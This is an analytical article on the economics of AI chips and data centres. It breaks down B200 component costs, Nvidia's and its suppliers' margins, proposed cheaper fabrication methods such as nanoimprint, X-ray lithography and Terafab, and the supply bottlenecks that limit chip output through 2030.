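Each B200 has two logic dies of about 800 mm², and Epoch AI assumes a wafer price of $17,000 and a yield of around 60%. About 62 whole dies of that size fit on a wafer, so about 37 work and each costs roughly $460, or a little over $900 for the pair. The 192 gigabytes of memory cost about $2,900, at about $15 per gigabyte.

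Failed packages and smaller parts account for the remaining $1,500. A failed package also wastes the dies and memory inside it. If 80% of packages work, each working chip takes 25% more silicon and memory to make than it contains, which adds about $950 to its cost.

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that a Blackwell chip would sell for $30,000 to $40,000, according to TechRadar. Epoch AI's estimate of an 80% margin implies a price of $32,000. A Tom's Hardware reader's estimate of a 99% margin is too high because it leaves out memory and packaging and assumes 100 good dies from a $20,000 wafer, more than would fit at that size. The reader compared the cost of two such dies with a chip price of $40,000.

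Nvidia rarely sells the chip alone, so no single price applies. Most Blackwell revenue comes from trays and boards that include other parts, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's margins on those to be below 80%.

If each rack draws 130 kilowatts, a gigawatt powers about 7,700 racks with 550,000 chips. The table breaks down the cost from the whole site to the dies, with each row included in the row above it.

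| What the money buys | Cost per gigawatt | Share of the site |
|---|---|---|
| Whole site | $38 billion | 100% |
| Servers | $21 billion | 56% |
| AI chips, at $32,000 each | $17.6 billion | 46% |
| Components of those chips, at $6,400 each | $3.5 billion | 9% |
| Logic dies, at $900 per chip | $0.5 billion | 1.3% |

Bernstein similarly estimates that chip foundries and memory makers each receive 3% to 4% of a site's capital cost, or $1 billion to $1.2 billion per gigawatt.

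### Memory costs more than logic

Memory typically costs more than logic in AI chips, as it does in the B200. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component costs across all AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. Packaging's share fell from 19% to 15% and that of other parts from 15% to 9%, while logic dies stayed at 13% to 14%. Total spending on components rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025.

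Memory accounted for about $20 billion of that $30 billion increase, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Newer chips have much more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 192 on the B200 and 80 on the H100.

According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI builds these totals by estimating how many chips of each type the companies made each quarter, then multiplying by the wafers, packaging and memory each chip needs, allowing for losses. Few of the inputs are public. To estimate the B200's packaging cost, for example, Epoch AI estimated how much of TSMC's advanced packaging revenue came from Nvidia and divided that by the number of chips. It gives each uncertain input a range and runs the calculation thousands of times with different values. In the most extreme combinations, memory's share at the end of 2025 could be as low as 54% or as high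 as 73%.

In April 2025, a US export rule left Nvidia with H20 chips that it had made for China and could not sell. Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory, which accountants value at production cost. At Epoch AI's estimated cost per chip, that comes to 600,000 to 700,000 chips. Independent reports gave the same range, which supports the estimate.

The component totals cover only the chip and leave out Nvidia's spending on research and software. They measure what chip designers pay their suppliers, so they include the suppliers' profits. Memory's share is probably out of date. Hardwareluxx's *SK hynix weiter mit historischen Umsatz- und Gewinnrekorden* (2026) reports that SK hynix, the largest supplier of HBM, raised its average price for DRAM, the class of memory that includes HBM, by almost 30% in the third quarter of 2026.

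### Who keeps the difference

Most of the gap between component cost and selling price goes to Nvidia. Nvidia reported revenue of $57.0 billion for the three months to October 2025. That was more than all four chip designers spent on components in all of 2025, although that revenue also includes networking and other products.

Gross margin is the share of a product's price left after the direct cost of making it. It pays for research, sales and administration, and the rest is operating profit. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia's operating expenses were only $9.2 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion, and its operating profit was 67% of revenue.

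| Company | Measure | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia (quarter to October) | Gross margin | 73.4% | 74.8% |
| TSMC | Gross margin | 59.5% | 66.4% |
| SK hynix | Operating margin | about 47% | 80% |

The TSMC figures come from Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026). TSMC's margin was higher in the second quarter of 2026, at 67.7%, before it began to ship more 2 nm chips. New processes usually earn less at first. The company expects a margin of 65% to 67% for the fourth quarter, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*.

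SK hynix's 80% (2026) is more striking because it is an operating margin, calculated after research and overheads. The 2025 figure follows from the profit and revenue growth reported in Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026). Both figures cover everything the company sells, including ordinary server memory and storage, so its margin on HBM could differ.

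Nvidia's margin comes on top of its suppliers' margins. Of the $6,400 that a B200 costs Nvidia, about $2,000 pays for dies and packaging from TSMC and $2,900 for memory. At the suppliers' margins in late 2025, these parts cost the suppliers roughly $2,350 to make. Adding the other $1,500 in full gives about $3,900, or 12% of the chip's price. Some of that is also profit, for the companies that sell machines and materials to the factories.

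### What Google and Amazon avoid by designing their own chips

Google and Amazon avoid Nvidia's margin by designing their own AI chips, the TPU and Trainium, but they still pay more than the chips cost to make. Google pays the chip company Broadcom to help turn its designs into finished chips, and Amazon uses Marvell and Alchip. TSMC and the memory makers also earn margins on these chips.

Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom earned about $5.5 billion from TPUs in its fiscal second quarter of 2026. It started with Broadcom's forecast of $10.7 billion in AI chip revenue, subtracted 40% for networking, and assigned 85% of the rest to Google. It also estimates that Google received about 441,000 TPUs in the first calendar quarter. Those figures imply a price of about $12,400 per TPU, less than half the price of a B200.

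That price is only a rough guide. The two quarters don't quite match, and the 90% interval on the number of chips is consistent with prices from $8,700 to $20,900. Epoch AI also derived the number of chips from revenue, so dividing revenue by chips mostly recovers the prices it had assumed. The average mixes the current TPU v7 with the older v6e, and neither does exactly the same work as a B200. A fair comparison would use the cost of a given amount of computing and include what Google spends on its own designers and software.

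Even so, Google probably saves more than half of what an Nvidia customer pays per chip. Design costs limit this option to companies that buy very large numbers of chips. Amazon received about 210,000 of its Trainium2 chips in the first quarter of 2025 and 335,000 in the fourth.

### What cheaper parts would save

If a part accounts for a fraction *f* of the total cost and becomes *k* times cheaper, the total falls from 1 to

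> 1 − f + f/k

If a part accounts for a fraction *f* of the total cost and becomes *k* times cheaper, the same budget buys 1 ÷ (1 − *f* + *f*/*k*) times as much computing. The saving can never exceed *f* of the original total cost.

If a new method cut the cost of fabricating logic dies by 90%, the total cost of the site would fall by about 1.2%, because logic dies make up 1.3% of it. Hardware progress at 1.4× a year gives the same saving in less than two weeks.

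Halving the price of memory would save more. The memory in the chips makes up 4.2% of the site's cost, so the total would fall by 2.1%. This wouldn't require better manufacturing. With an operating margin of 80%, SK hynix could halve its prices and still keep 60% of its reduced revenue as operating profit.

Removing Nvidia's margin would have a much larger effect. A B200 sells for $25,600 more than its components cost, which adds up to about $14 billion for the site. Without that margin, the site would cost 63% as much, and the same budget would buy 1.6 times the computing.

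All of this assumes that Nvidia lowers its price by exactly the amount it saves. If it kept its price unchanged, buyers would save nothing. If it kept its 80% margin, each $1 cut in component costs would lower the price by $5. The table includes this last case.

| Change | Share of site cost (*f*) | New cost, if Nvidia passes on the saving | New cost, if Nvidia keeps an 80% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
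| Logic fabrication at a tenth of the cost | 1.3% | 98.8% | 94.1% |
| Memory at half the price | 4.2% | 97.9% | 89.5% |
| Nvidia's margin removed | 37% | 63% | – |

Cheaper logic would therefore save a few per cent at most. Removing Nvidia's margin first would make little difference, since logic dies would still be only about 2% of the remaining cost. Even if the AI chips were free, the buildings, networking and the rest of the servers would still cost about $20 billion, so the same budget would buy less than twice as much computing. If the new method worked for all silicon, network chips and host processors would probably become cheaper too, but transformers and cooling pipes would not.

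These results depend on the cost of everything besides the chip. The site costs about $69,000 per chip, while Nesov estimates $55,000 for a Blackwell system. Using his figure, removing Nvidia's margin would cut the total by 47%, so the same budget would buy 1.9 times as much compute. His estimate for an H100 system was higher, at 2.5 times, because the chip made up more of that system's cost.

Nvidia's margin is about 40% of the site's yearly cost, slightly more than its 37% share of the initial cost, because chips wear out faster than buildings.

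A developer can remove the margin only once. A 1.6× gain equals about 17 months of hardware progress at 1.4× a year, and a 1.9× gain equals less than two years. Fabrication could in principle keep getting cheaper, but each improvement would affect only a small share of the cost.

### Will competition reduce the margins?

Nvidia's margin per chip fell from the H100 to the newer B200. The investment firm Raymond James estimated that an H100 cost $3,320 to make and a B200 more than $6,000, according to TechRadar, while the selling prices were similar. SemiAnalysis put the margin above 85% for the H100 and at about 80% for the B200.

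Nvidia expects its overall gross margin to fall again, from 74.8% to between 71% and 72% in the quarter ending in January 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). The cause is higher supplier prices rather than competition, and Nvidia is absorbing the increase on orders it has already accepted. It plans to charge new prices in the following fiscal year and expects the margin to recover to 72% or 73%. Raising prices would be harder for a company that feared losing customers to cheaper chips.

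The main reason to expect competition is the size of the possible saving. The cloud companies are Nvidia's largest customers, and they have the money and the volume to design their own chips. Nvidia's sales to them rose 71% in a year, while sales to other data-centre customers rose 195%. That could mean the cloud companies are starting to rely more on their own chips, although they are still buying much more from Nvidia than they were a year earlier. When an analyst asked whether Nvidia would accept lower margins to defend its market share against such chips, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, largely avoided the question.

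Epoch AI estimates that during 2025 Nvidia's share of TSMC's advanced packaging for AI chips rose from 53.4% to 58.5%, and its share of the world's HBM rose from 45.6% to 69.3%. The HBM share rose partly because each Nvidia chip had more memory.

Any rival needs the same memory and packaging, and Nvidia has reserved large amounts of both. Its commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months, mainly through multi-year memory contracts. It expects to receive $203 billion worth of these in its next fiscal year. Even if Google designs a chip as good as Nvidia's, it might not be able to buy enough parts to replace the Nvidia chips it uses.

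The memory makers' margins look safe for longer. SK hynix expects demand to exceed supply through 2030 and has long-term agreements for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity. The company has an interest in predicting shortages, and the memory industry has historically gone through booms and gluts, but customers who sign multi-year contracts evidently share some of its concern about supply.

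Scarcity will probably keep the combined margins high until at least 2028, even if the split between the companies changes. Nvidia's guidance shows how the split can change, with money it used to keep now going to its suppliers while the buyer pays the same price or more.

Competition could still bring a partial saving once supply catches up with demand. If Nvidia's margin on the chip fell from 80% to 50% and its component costs stayed the same, a B200 would sell for $12,800, close to the rough figure for a TPU. The site would then cost 28% less, and a budget would buy about 1.4 times as much computing, the same gain as one year of ordinary hardware progress.

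## Whether chips could be made in a much cheaper way

Competition can remove only the profit in a chip's price. The optimists of 2021 hoped for a larger saving from a manufacturing method that would make processors almost as cheap per unit of area as television screens.

### Processors and television panels

A 2 nm wafer at $30,000 costs about $424,000 per square metre. Counterpoint Research's *LCD TV Panel Prices Start to Decline in July* (2026) puts the price of mid-sized television panels since mid-2023 at $139 to $167 per square metre. At $140 per square metre, a wafer would cost about $10, roughly 1/3,000 of the $30,000 price.

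Profit explains only a little of the gap. In a worked example for a 5 nm wafer, SemiAnalysis' *Die Size And Reticle Conundrum* assumes a foundry gross margin of about 50%. At that margin, TSMC would spend $15,000 to make a 2 nm wafer. Chinese panel makers earn a small profit with the help of subsidies, and Taiwanese ones roughly break even. Production costs therefore still differ about 1,500-fold.

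Screens are cheap mainly because they have so few transistors. A 4K television has about 25 million coloured dots, and each needs at least one transistor. The table compares a 55-inch panel with a large AI die made at 2 nm, using the density gains reported since the H100.

| | Television panel | Large AI die at 2 nm |
|---|---|---|
| Price per m² | $140 | $424,000 |
| Transistors per mm² | about 30 | about 175 million |
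| Cost per billion transistors | about $4,700 | about $5.60 |

Per transistor, the screen costs more than 800 times as much as the processor, so making processors with today's panel equipment would save nothing. A cheaper method would still have to make features a few nanometres wide, and most of a chip's cost comes from working at that size.

A complete chip has 50 to 100 patterned layers, according to Koch and Patel (2025), in *Nanoimprint Lithography*. A 5 nm design uses about a dozen masks for EUV machines and a few dozen for older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) ones. The wafer spends about ten weeks cycling through exposure, etching and deposition. Small losses compound over so many layers, so if each of 60 layers spoiled 1% of the dies, only 55% would work.

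Every layer also has to line up with the ones below. Patel, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *How to Kill 2 Monopolies with 1 Tool*, give a rule of thumb that the misalignment should stay within a tenth of the feature size, or about 1.2 nm for a 12 nm line.

The machines that achieve this precision are expensive and process a small area at a time. An EUV scanner costs around $235 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *American startup Substrate promises 2nm class chipmaking with particle accelerators*. At its advertised top speed, it exposes one layer on 220 wafers an hour, or about 16 m² of silicon. In the largest panel factories, a single sheet of glass yields eight 65-inch panels, with a total area equal to about 130 wafers.

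### What cheaper patterning could save

Most proposals for cheaper chips replace lithography, the step that prints the pattern of each layer. SemiAnalysis estimates that lithography accounts for nearly a third of the cost of processing a 5 nm wafer, more than any other item. This figure is approximate because the firm published altered versions of its private estimates. It expects the share to be lower on most other processes, and estimates 10% to 12% for flash memory.

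Free lithography would cut the cost of processing a 5 nm wafer by about a third. Lithography at a quarter of today's cost would cut it by 25%. Deposition, etching and the other steps would cost the same as before, unless the new method also made some of them unnecessary.

Improvements to single steps save much less. Applied Materials, an equipment maker, sells a machine that reshapes a printed pattern so that one EUV exposure can do the work of two. SemiAnalysis' *EUV Requirements Halved* reports Applied Materials' estimate that, for each layer, this saves $50 of manufacturing cost per wafer, plus $250 million of equipment for every 100,000 wafers of monthly capacity. Spread over five years, the equipment saving adds about $42 per wafer. Together, the savings for each layer that uses the machine are about half a per cent of the price of a $17,000 wafer. SemiAnalysis' own figures differ from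 Applied Materials'.

### Stamping the pattern

Nanoimprint lithography presses a patterned template into liquid resin. In Canon's machine, an inkjet printer places droplets of resin to match the pattern. The template bulges slightly so that its centre touches first and pushes excess resin outwards. Once the resin has filled the pattern, a flash of ultraviolet light hardens it. The machine then lifts the template and moves to the next part of the wafer. Each imprint takes about 1.3 seconds.

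Koch and Patel estimate that a machine with four of these units costs about a tenth as much as an EUV scanner and processes 100 wafers an hour. Its cost per wafer would then be about a quarter of the scanner's. On its *FPA-1200NZ2C* product page, Canon says only that printing a complex pattern in one imprint may reduce the cost of ownership.

The templates wear out quickly, which removes most of this advantage. Customers who have tried the machine report that a template lasts about 50 wafers, which one unit gets through in two hours. Canon claims more than ten times that, but a conventional mask lasts for well over 100,000 wafers because nothing touches it. Any damage to a template also prints a defect on every later die. Checking each template takes about as long as using it up, so Koch and Patel calculate that one modern factory would need roughly the world's annual output of mask inspection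 machines. Alignment errors are also about four times too large. Koch and Patel consider that problem solvable but see no clear solution to the wear.

Nanoimprint lithography has missed its target dates before. Canon hoped for mass production by 2019, and the Japanese memory maker Kioxia then reportedly planned to start in 2025, according to Asia Times' *Canon on cusp of nanoimprint chip-making revolution* (2022). In late 2025, Kioxia and its American rival Micron were still testing Canon's machine and complaining about defects. Asia Times also cites a theoretical 40% cut in processing costs. That is more than a chipmaker would save on a whole wafer if lithography were free, so the figure probably covers only the patterning steps.

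Canon made its first official sale of the machine in 2024 (van Gerven, *Canon finds first customer for nanoimprint tool*, 2024). The buyer, the Texas Institute for Electronics, planned to use it for research and prototypes, according to Canon (2024). One supplier, Dai Nippon Printing, still aims to mass-produce templates for 1.4 nm-class chips in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Japan's DNP targets 2027 mass production of 1.4nm nanoimprint templates*. But for a December 2026 trade show, Canon planned to feature a use of nanoimprint technology to flatten wafers, along with a new conventional DUV scanner, according to HeadTopics' *キヤノン、ウエハー平坦化技術やArFドライ露光装置を紹介へ* (2026).

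The Chinese start-up Prinano says nanoimprint cuts its costs by 90%, according to Uko (2026), *Chinese startup claims photonic chip production without DUV lithography*. Prinano uses the technique to make photonic chips, which guide light, on 8-inch wafers. Liu (2026), in *Chinese start-up says its nanoimprint tech can produce optical chips without DUV*, notes a debate over nanoimprint's value for large volumes and for other kinds of chips.

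Nanoscale offset printing uses an inked stamp to transfer material from a master wafer directly to the target. It should be quick, but the optimists themselves expected its resolution to fall just short of the best photolithography's. Even if it worked well, a factory would still need EUV for the finest layers, which are the most expensive to print.

Directed self-assembly uses chemistry to form the finest details of a chip. Engineers coat the wafer with a polymer whose molecules have two parts that repel each other. When heated, the parts separate into regular stripes or dots, and a pattern printed by lithography controls where these form. The material cannot produce the irregular layout of a processor without that pattern, so it supplements lithography rather than replacing it. Patel and colleagues expect Intel to use it on its 14A process to help print a layer with a single EUV exposure.

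### X-rays and free-electron lasers

Substrate, a San Francisco start-up, wants to replace EUV with X-rays, whose shorter wavelength can print finer lines. Its machine accelerates electrons to nearly the speed of light and sends them between magnets, which make them emit X-rays, according to 莊 in *挑戰台積電與ASML！美國新創Substrate押注X射線微影*. Substrate says the machine will cost about $50 million. ASML, the Dutch company that makes all EUV scanners, charges around $380 million for its most advanced model.

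James Proud, Substrate's chief executive, claims he can cut the cost of a leading-edge wafer from $100,000 to about $10,000 by the end of the decade (TrendForce, 2025). But the $100,000 is Substrate's own projection of future costs. The saving would be two-thirds instead of 90% when compared with a 2 nm wafer at $30,000 today.

Patel and colleagues modelled a 5 nm-class process and found a 25% cost reduction under the most favourable assumptions. They expect a similar result at 2 nm. If TSMC spends $15,000 on a 2 nm wafer, a 25% saving lowers that to about $11,250. Substrate could come close to its $10,000 target by selling wafers at cost, but most of the price reduction would come from giving up profit. Patel and colleagues' firm has worked with Substrate since 2022, although they had no access to its confidential information for the assessment.

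The published evidence is mainly patterns that Substrate printed at American national laboratories. They include lines 12 nm wide, but these repeat every 36 nm, and chips at 2 nm and below need lines that repeat roughly every 20 to 22 nm. Substrate reports alignment errors of up to 1.6 nm, compared with about 0.9 nm on ASML's latest machines. X-rays can also damage transistors already on the wafer, and 莊 reports that Substrate has to develop new resists, masks and optics. Hutcheson (2025), in *The Chip Insider®– Substrate X-Ray Lithography*, mocks the press coverage of a company with $100 million in funding and no product for sale. Patel and colleagues expect volume production at the end of the decade in the very best case, while experts cited by 莊 expect it to take at least five more years.

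xLight, another American start-up, would keep ASML's scanners and replace only their light source. Its free-electron laser sends fast electrons through a row of magnets. The light they emit pushes them into tight bunches, which then emit in step and produce a much more intense beam. One laser outside the factory could supply up to 20 scanners.

xLight's chairman, Pat Gelsinger, says this could raise wafer output by 30% to 40%, according to IBS Electronics' *U.S. Finalizes $150M CHIPS Award for xLight to Advance Next-Generation EUV Lithography* (2026). If a scanner exposes 40% more wafers at no extra cost, its cost per wafer falls by 29%. Lithography is a third of the processing cost, and EUV is only part of lithography, so the saving on the whole wafer is less than 10%. Patel and colleagues also point out that the scanner's moving stages and the heating of its mirrors would limit the gain.

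xLight had not exposed any wafers by October 2025. In June 2026 the American government signed a final award of $150 million for a prototype in Albany, New York, according to NIST (2026), and the company was seeking another $350 million, as Dina (2026), in *xLight EUV bet*, reports.

### Stacked logic and whole-wafer chips

Stacking makes flash memory cheaper because manufacturers deposit more than a hundred plain layers and then etch holes through many of them at once, so the whole stack needs only a few patterning steps. Optimists in 2021 imagined doing something similar with 100 layers of logic, which would put 100 trillion transistors on a 3 cm by 3 cm die.

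Logic is harder to stack cheaply because each layer of transistors needs its own detailed wiring, and therefore its own masks and exposures. Ten layers made on separate wafers cost at least as much as ten ordinary wafers. Stacking also compounds defects. If 60% of dies work and the manufacturer bonds them without testing, only 36% of two-layer stacks and fewer than 1% of ten-layer stacks work. Testing the dies first avoids most of that loss but adds work. The main benefit of stacking is shorter wires, which save energy and carry data faster, though heat from the inner layers is harder to remove.

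Wafer-scale chips make better use of silicon. Cerebras includes spare cores in its wafer-sized processor so that the processor can route around defects. It covers 46,225 mm², or 65% of the wafer, while 35 working H100s cover only 40%. Each square millimetre of working silicon therefore costs 38% less. But logic dies make up only 1.3% of the cost of a data centre filled with B200s, so the same improvement would save only about half a per cent of that cost.

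Cerebras also avoids some packaging and memory costs by keeping data in SRAM on the wafer. Its second-generation machine had 40 gigabytes of SRAM, compared with 2,800 gigabytes of HBM on the 35 H100s. A large model has to be stored in memory outside the wafer, which makes a direct cost comparison difficult.

### Learning from experience

Chips could also become cheaper without a new method if manufacturers kept improving the current one. In many industries, unit cost falls by a roughly fixed percentage each time cumulative output doubles:

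> cost of the *n*th unit = cost of the first unit × n^(−b)

If *b* is 0.32, each doubling of cumulative output cuts the cost by 20%. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) found this average rate across seven generations of memory chips from 1974 to 1992. At that rate, cumulative output must grow about 1,300-fold for the cost to fall tenfold. Closing a 1,500-fold cost gap with television panels would take 33 doublings, which would raise cumulative output to billions of times today's level.

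Irwin and Klenow also found that experience with one generation did little to reduce the cost of the next. Much of the learning in a chip factory is finding the causes of defects in a particular process, and a new process brings new tools, materials and defects. Within one generation, improving yield can also lower costs only so far. Raising the yield of a die from 60% to 100% cuts its cost by 40%, a reduction that takes a little over two doublings of cumulative output at the historical rate.

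A manufacturer could keep the same process for much longer, particularly once transistors stop shrinking. The largest saving would then come from using machines that are already paid for. Bajarin's capacity estimates imply about $9,700 of capital cost per 2 nm wafer if the factory recovers its investment in five years. If a wafer costs $15,000 to make, including that capital cost, it would cost about $5,300 after the five years, plus any extra repairs.

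That could reduce costs more than any of the lithography proposals, but it doesn't help much while the industry is expanding, because adding capacity requires new machines. Customers might not benefit, since TSMC plans to raise prices even on its old processes.

### Musk's Terafab

Elon Musk proposes to build on a much larger scale. Tesla and SpaceX have begun work on Terafab in Grimes County, Texas, a complex that would make logic and memory chips and package them. *Everything's bigger in Texas* (Hong, 2026) reports that the planned floor area is 100 million square feet, more than five times that of the world's largest building, and that the aim is to produce enough chips each year to draw more than a terawatt of power. The target is a million wafers a month, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *1 тераватт вычислительных мощностей и 1 млн кремниевых пластин в месяц* (2026). TSMC's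 entire 5 nm capacity in 2024 was a little over 150,000 wafers a month.

The announced budget doesn't match that target. The first phase costs $16.8 billion. Earlier planning documents gave $55 billion for initial construction and up to $119 billion with expansions, according to Origo's *Megkezdődött Elon Musk gigantikus chipgyárának építése, ez lehet a világ legnagyobb épülete* (2026). The table shows how much capacity each sum would buy at Bajarin's estimate of $28 billion to $30 billion for 50,000 advanced wafers a month.

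| Investment | Wafers per month |
|---|---|
| $16.8 billion | 28,000–30,000 |
| $55 billion | 92,000–98,000 |
| $119 billion | 198,000–212,000 |
| $560–600 billion | 1 million |

Some of the million wafers may be for memory, so the cost of logic factories is only a rough guide. Still, Musk would have to build for about a fifth of the usual cost or spend roughly five times the highest published figure. Even a million logic wafers a month would fall short of the terawatt, since with chips like the B200, each year's output would supply systems drawing about 0.4 terawatts.

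A larger factory can spread the cost of process development, utilities and management over more wafers. But machines are a large part of the cost, and their number rises with output. Making five times as many wafers takes about five times as many scanners, unless each scanner works faster. Terafab's clearest saving would be the profit that Tesla and SpaceX now pay to outside manufacturers. In applications for tax relief, the owners said the project would miss its minimum rate of return in Texas without the relief, though applicants have an incentive to say so.

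Construction of Terafab is at an early stage. Origo reports that the industry data firm Dodge counted it among the projects that started in October 2026. Photographs described in iXBT's *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab обретает формы* (2026) show new buildings on the site in November. But according to KXXV's *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County*, the official construction window opened only on 1 December, and the county was still reviewing permits. Work on the site has probably begun, but not yet on the main factory.

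Tesla is also building a research factory in Austin for about $3 billion, with capacity for a few thousand wafers a month. In May, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon’s Terafab Is Moving at “Light Speed”* (2026) reported that the factory was expected to produce small batches of Tesla's AI5 chip in 2026. By November, the target was a first working test chip in May or June 2027 and volume production at Terafab in the third quarter of 2028.

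That leaves little more than a year to get from a test chip to a process finer than 2 nm that works at scale. Musk says his companies will run the factory themselves, with Intel expected to remain a partner. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Says Tesla, SpaceX, xAI Chip Project to Kick Off in Texas* (2026) notes that he has no background in chip production and a history of over-promising on schedules. The factory could be working by 2028, but it is unlikely to produce large volumes of advanced chips that year.

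### Chip factories built by AI and robots

AI might eventually make chip factories cheaper. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought describe a feedback loop in which AI systems and robots take over chip production, the extra chips run more AI systems, and those systems build more factories. If machines did all the work, the price of a chip could fall towards the cost of its energy and raw materials, as long as the machines' owners passed on the saving.

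Automating only the chip factory would cut costs much less. Staff, materials, electricity and upkeep make up only about $5,300 of the $15,000 cost of a 2 nm wafer, so a factory with no staff would save less than 35%. The proponents' best reply is that the price of a scanner is also largely the cost of labor, at ASML and at the suppliers of its lasers and mirrors. Robots would have to take over that work across the whole supply chain before scanners became cheap.

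They would also have to wait for physical processes. An engineer who changes an early step may wait about ten weeks to see the effect on a finished wafer, so only about five such experiments can be run one after another in a year. AI could run many experiments in parallel and replace some with simulations, but existing chipmakers are slow to accept changes. Patel and colleagues report that factories still use yellow lighting in their lithography areas even though the light-sensitive chemicals no longer require it. A new company with automated research might move faster, though it would still need machines that take years to order and install.

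Automation on this scale would also reduce costs that cheaper lithography would not. A one-gigawatt data centre needs about $14 billion of buildings, power equipment and cabling, compared with $0.5 billion of logic dies. Robots that could build a chip factory could probably build most of this too. If they halved this $14 billion, they would save about 18% of the site's total cost, many times what free logic dies would save.

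## Whether more money buys more chips or higher prices

Manufacturers could make far more AI chips with today's methods, but they need years to expand. When budgets grow faster than output, part of the extra money buys chips and the rest only raises prices. Suppose spending on AI chips doubles in a year when output can rise by only 30%. Spending is price times quantity, so the average price has to be

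> 2 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 1.54

times as high, an increase of 54%.

Economists measure this response with the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which output rises when the price rises by 1%. If the elasticity is a constant *ε*, multiplying spending by *s* multiplies output by s^(ε ÷ (1 + ε)). In the example, the elasticity is about 0.6.

| Elasticity of supply | Output when spending doubles | Price when spending doubles |
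|---|---|---|
| 0 (output fixed) | 1× | 2× |
| 0.6 | 1.3× | 1.54× |
| 1 | 1.41× | 1.41× |
| 3 | 1.68× | 1.19× |
| Unlimited | 2× | 1× |

This assumes that sellers charge whatever buyers will pay, but TSMC often doesn't. Maruccia reports in *TSMC struggles to meet surging AI chip demand amid data center boom* that early in 2026 TSMC turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more AI chips. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors that it could meet only about a third of the demand for its most advanced chips. When a supplier rations chips like this, extra money buys no more of them that year and goes into orders for later years.

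### Why supply is slow at first

For the first year or so, the main way to make more AI chips is to take factory capacity from other products. That was fairly easy for processor dies. Epoch AI points out that the four largest American designers of AI chips used only about 11% of leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 2025, so they could outbid the makers of phones and PCs.

AI chips have little room left to take wafers from other products. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reports SemiAnalysis' estimate that AI takes just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm wafers in 2026 and will take 86% in 2027. That shift alone would raise the supply of AI wafers by about 43%. Going from 86% to 100% would add only another 16%, and after that the supply could grow no faster than TSMC's total 3 nm output.

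Suppliers have good reasons to build cautiously. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said in a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, that memory makers lost money in 2023 and had started no new factories for three or four years. Long-context AI models need a lot of memory, but he says that demand took about a year to raise prices, and memory makers took another three to six months to start building. TSMC's capital spending did not pass its earlier peak until 2025, more than two years after the AI boom began. If demand collapsed, TSMC would be left with idle production lines, as it was after the pandemic.

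Supply is much more flexible over several years, because new factories open and rival manufacturers win orders. Prices can then fall below their starting level, as memory chip prices did before manufacturers' losses in 2023.

### The supply chain, step by step

The table follows the supply chain from lithography to electricity. Most of the lead times come from Epoch AI, the figures for ASML and turbines from Patel, and the packaging figures from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), which summarises a Taiwanese news report.

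| Step | Capacity in 2026 | Planned expansion | Time to add more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography tools (ASML) | about 70 EUV scanners a year | 80 in 2027, just over 100 by 2030 | 12–18 months for delivery |
| Leading-edge wafers (TSMC) | roughly 150,000 3 nm wafers a month | new 2 nm and 3 nm lines in Japan and Arizona in 2027 | 2 years to upgrade a factory, 4–5 for a new one |
| Advanced packaging (TSMC) | 130,000 wafers a month by the end of the year | 260,000 by 2028 | shorter than for a chip factory |
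| High-bandwidth memory | sold out | new factories from late 2027 or 2028 | about 2 years |
| Data centres | largest site about 1.1 million H100-equivalents | 3.7 million by January 2028 | about 2 years for a gigawatt |
| Power | about 60 GW of large gas turbines a year | hundreds of gigawatts of gas equipment on order | 2–3 years for a large plant |

Patel expects the supply of ASML's EUV scanners to become the tightest limit by 2028 or 2029. He calculates that a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 of memory, which together need about 2 million EUV exposures. A scanner that handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time makes about 590,000 exposures a year, so producing a gigawatt of chips a year takes about three and a half scanners. He expects the world to have about 700 scanners by 2030, enough for 200 GW of AI chips a year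 if they all made only AI chips.

Patel puts additions in 2026 at 20 to 30 GW. Reaching 200 GW in four years would require them to grow 1.6× to 1.8× a year. If energy efficiency also improves 1.3× to 1.4× a year and a gigawatt still needs the same number of exposures, new computing capacity could grow 2.1× to 2.5× a year until 2030. If phones and PCs kept half the scanners, the rate would be about 1.8× to 2.1×. After 2030, adding 100 scanners a year to a fleet of 700 would expand it by only 14%. Patel leaves out improvements in scanner speed, and his figure of 75 wafers an hour is about a third of the advertised top speed, so the ceiling could be considerably higher.

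Paying ASML more would not raise scanner output much in the short run. Three and a half scanners cost about $1.2 billion and can make the chips for a $50 billion data centre every year. If their cost is spread over five years, doubling their price would add about half a per cent to the cost of each data centre. But the supply of parts and skilled people limits output. Patel estimates that Carl Zeiss, which makes the mirrors, has fewer than 1,000 people on the work, and ASML's suppliers and their suppliers number more than 10,000.

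TSMC first needs clean rooms, the dust-free halls that hold the tools, and Patel considers these the main bottleneck in 2026 and 2027. Within two quarters, TSMC nearly doubled its estimate of the equipment it needs, and its programme of 20 factories still falls short of demand, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's 20-Fab Expansion Fails to Meet AI Demand* (2026). The table's figure of 150,000 wafers a month is a round number from Patel's interviewer, but it is at least plausible, since 60% of it would supply about 20 GW of Rubin chips a year.

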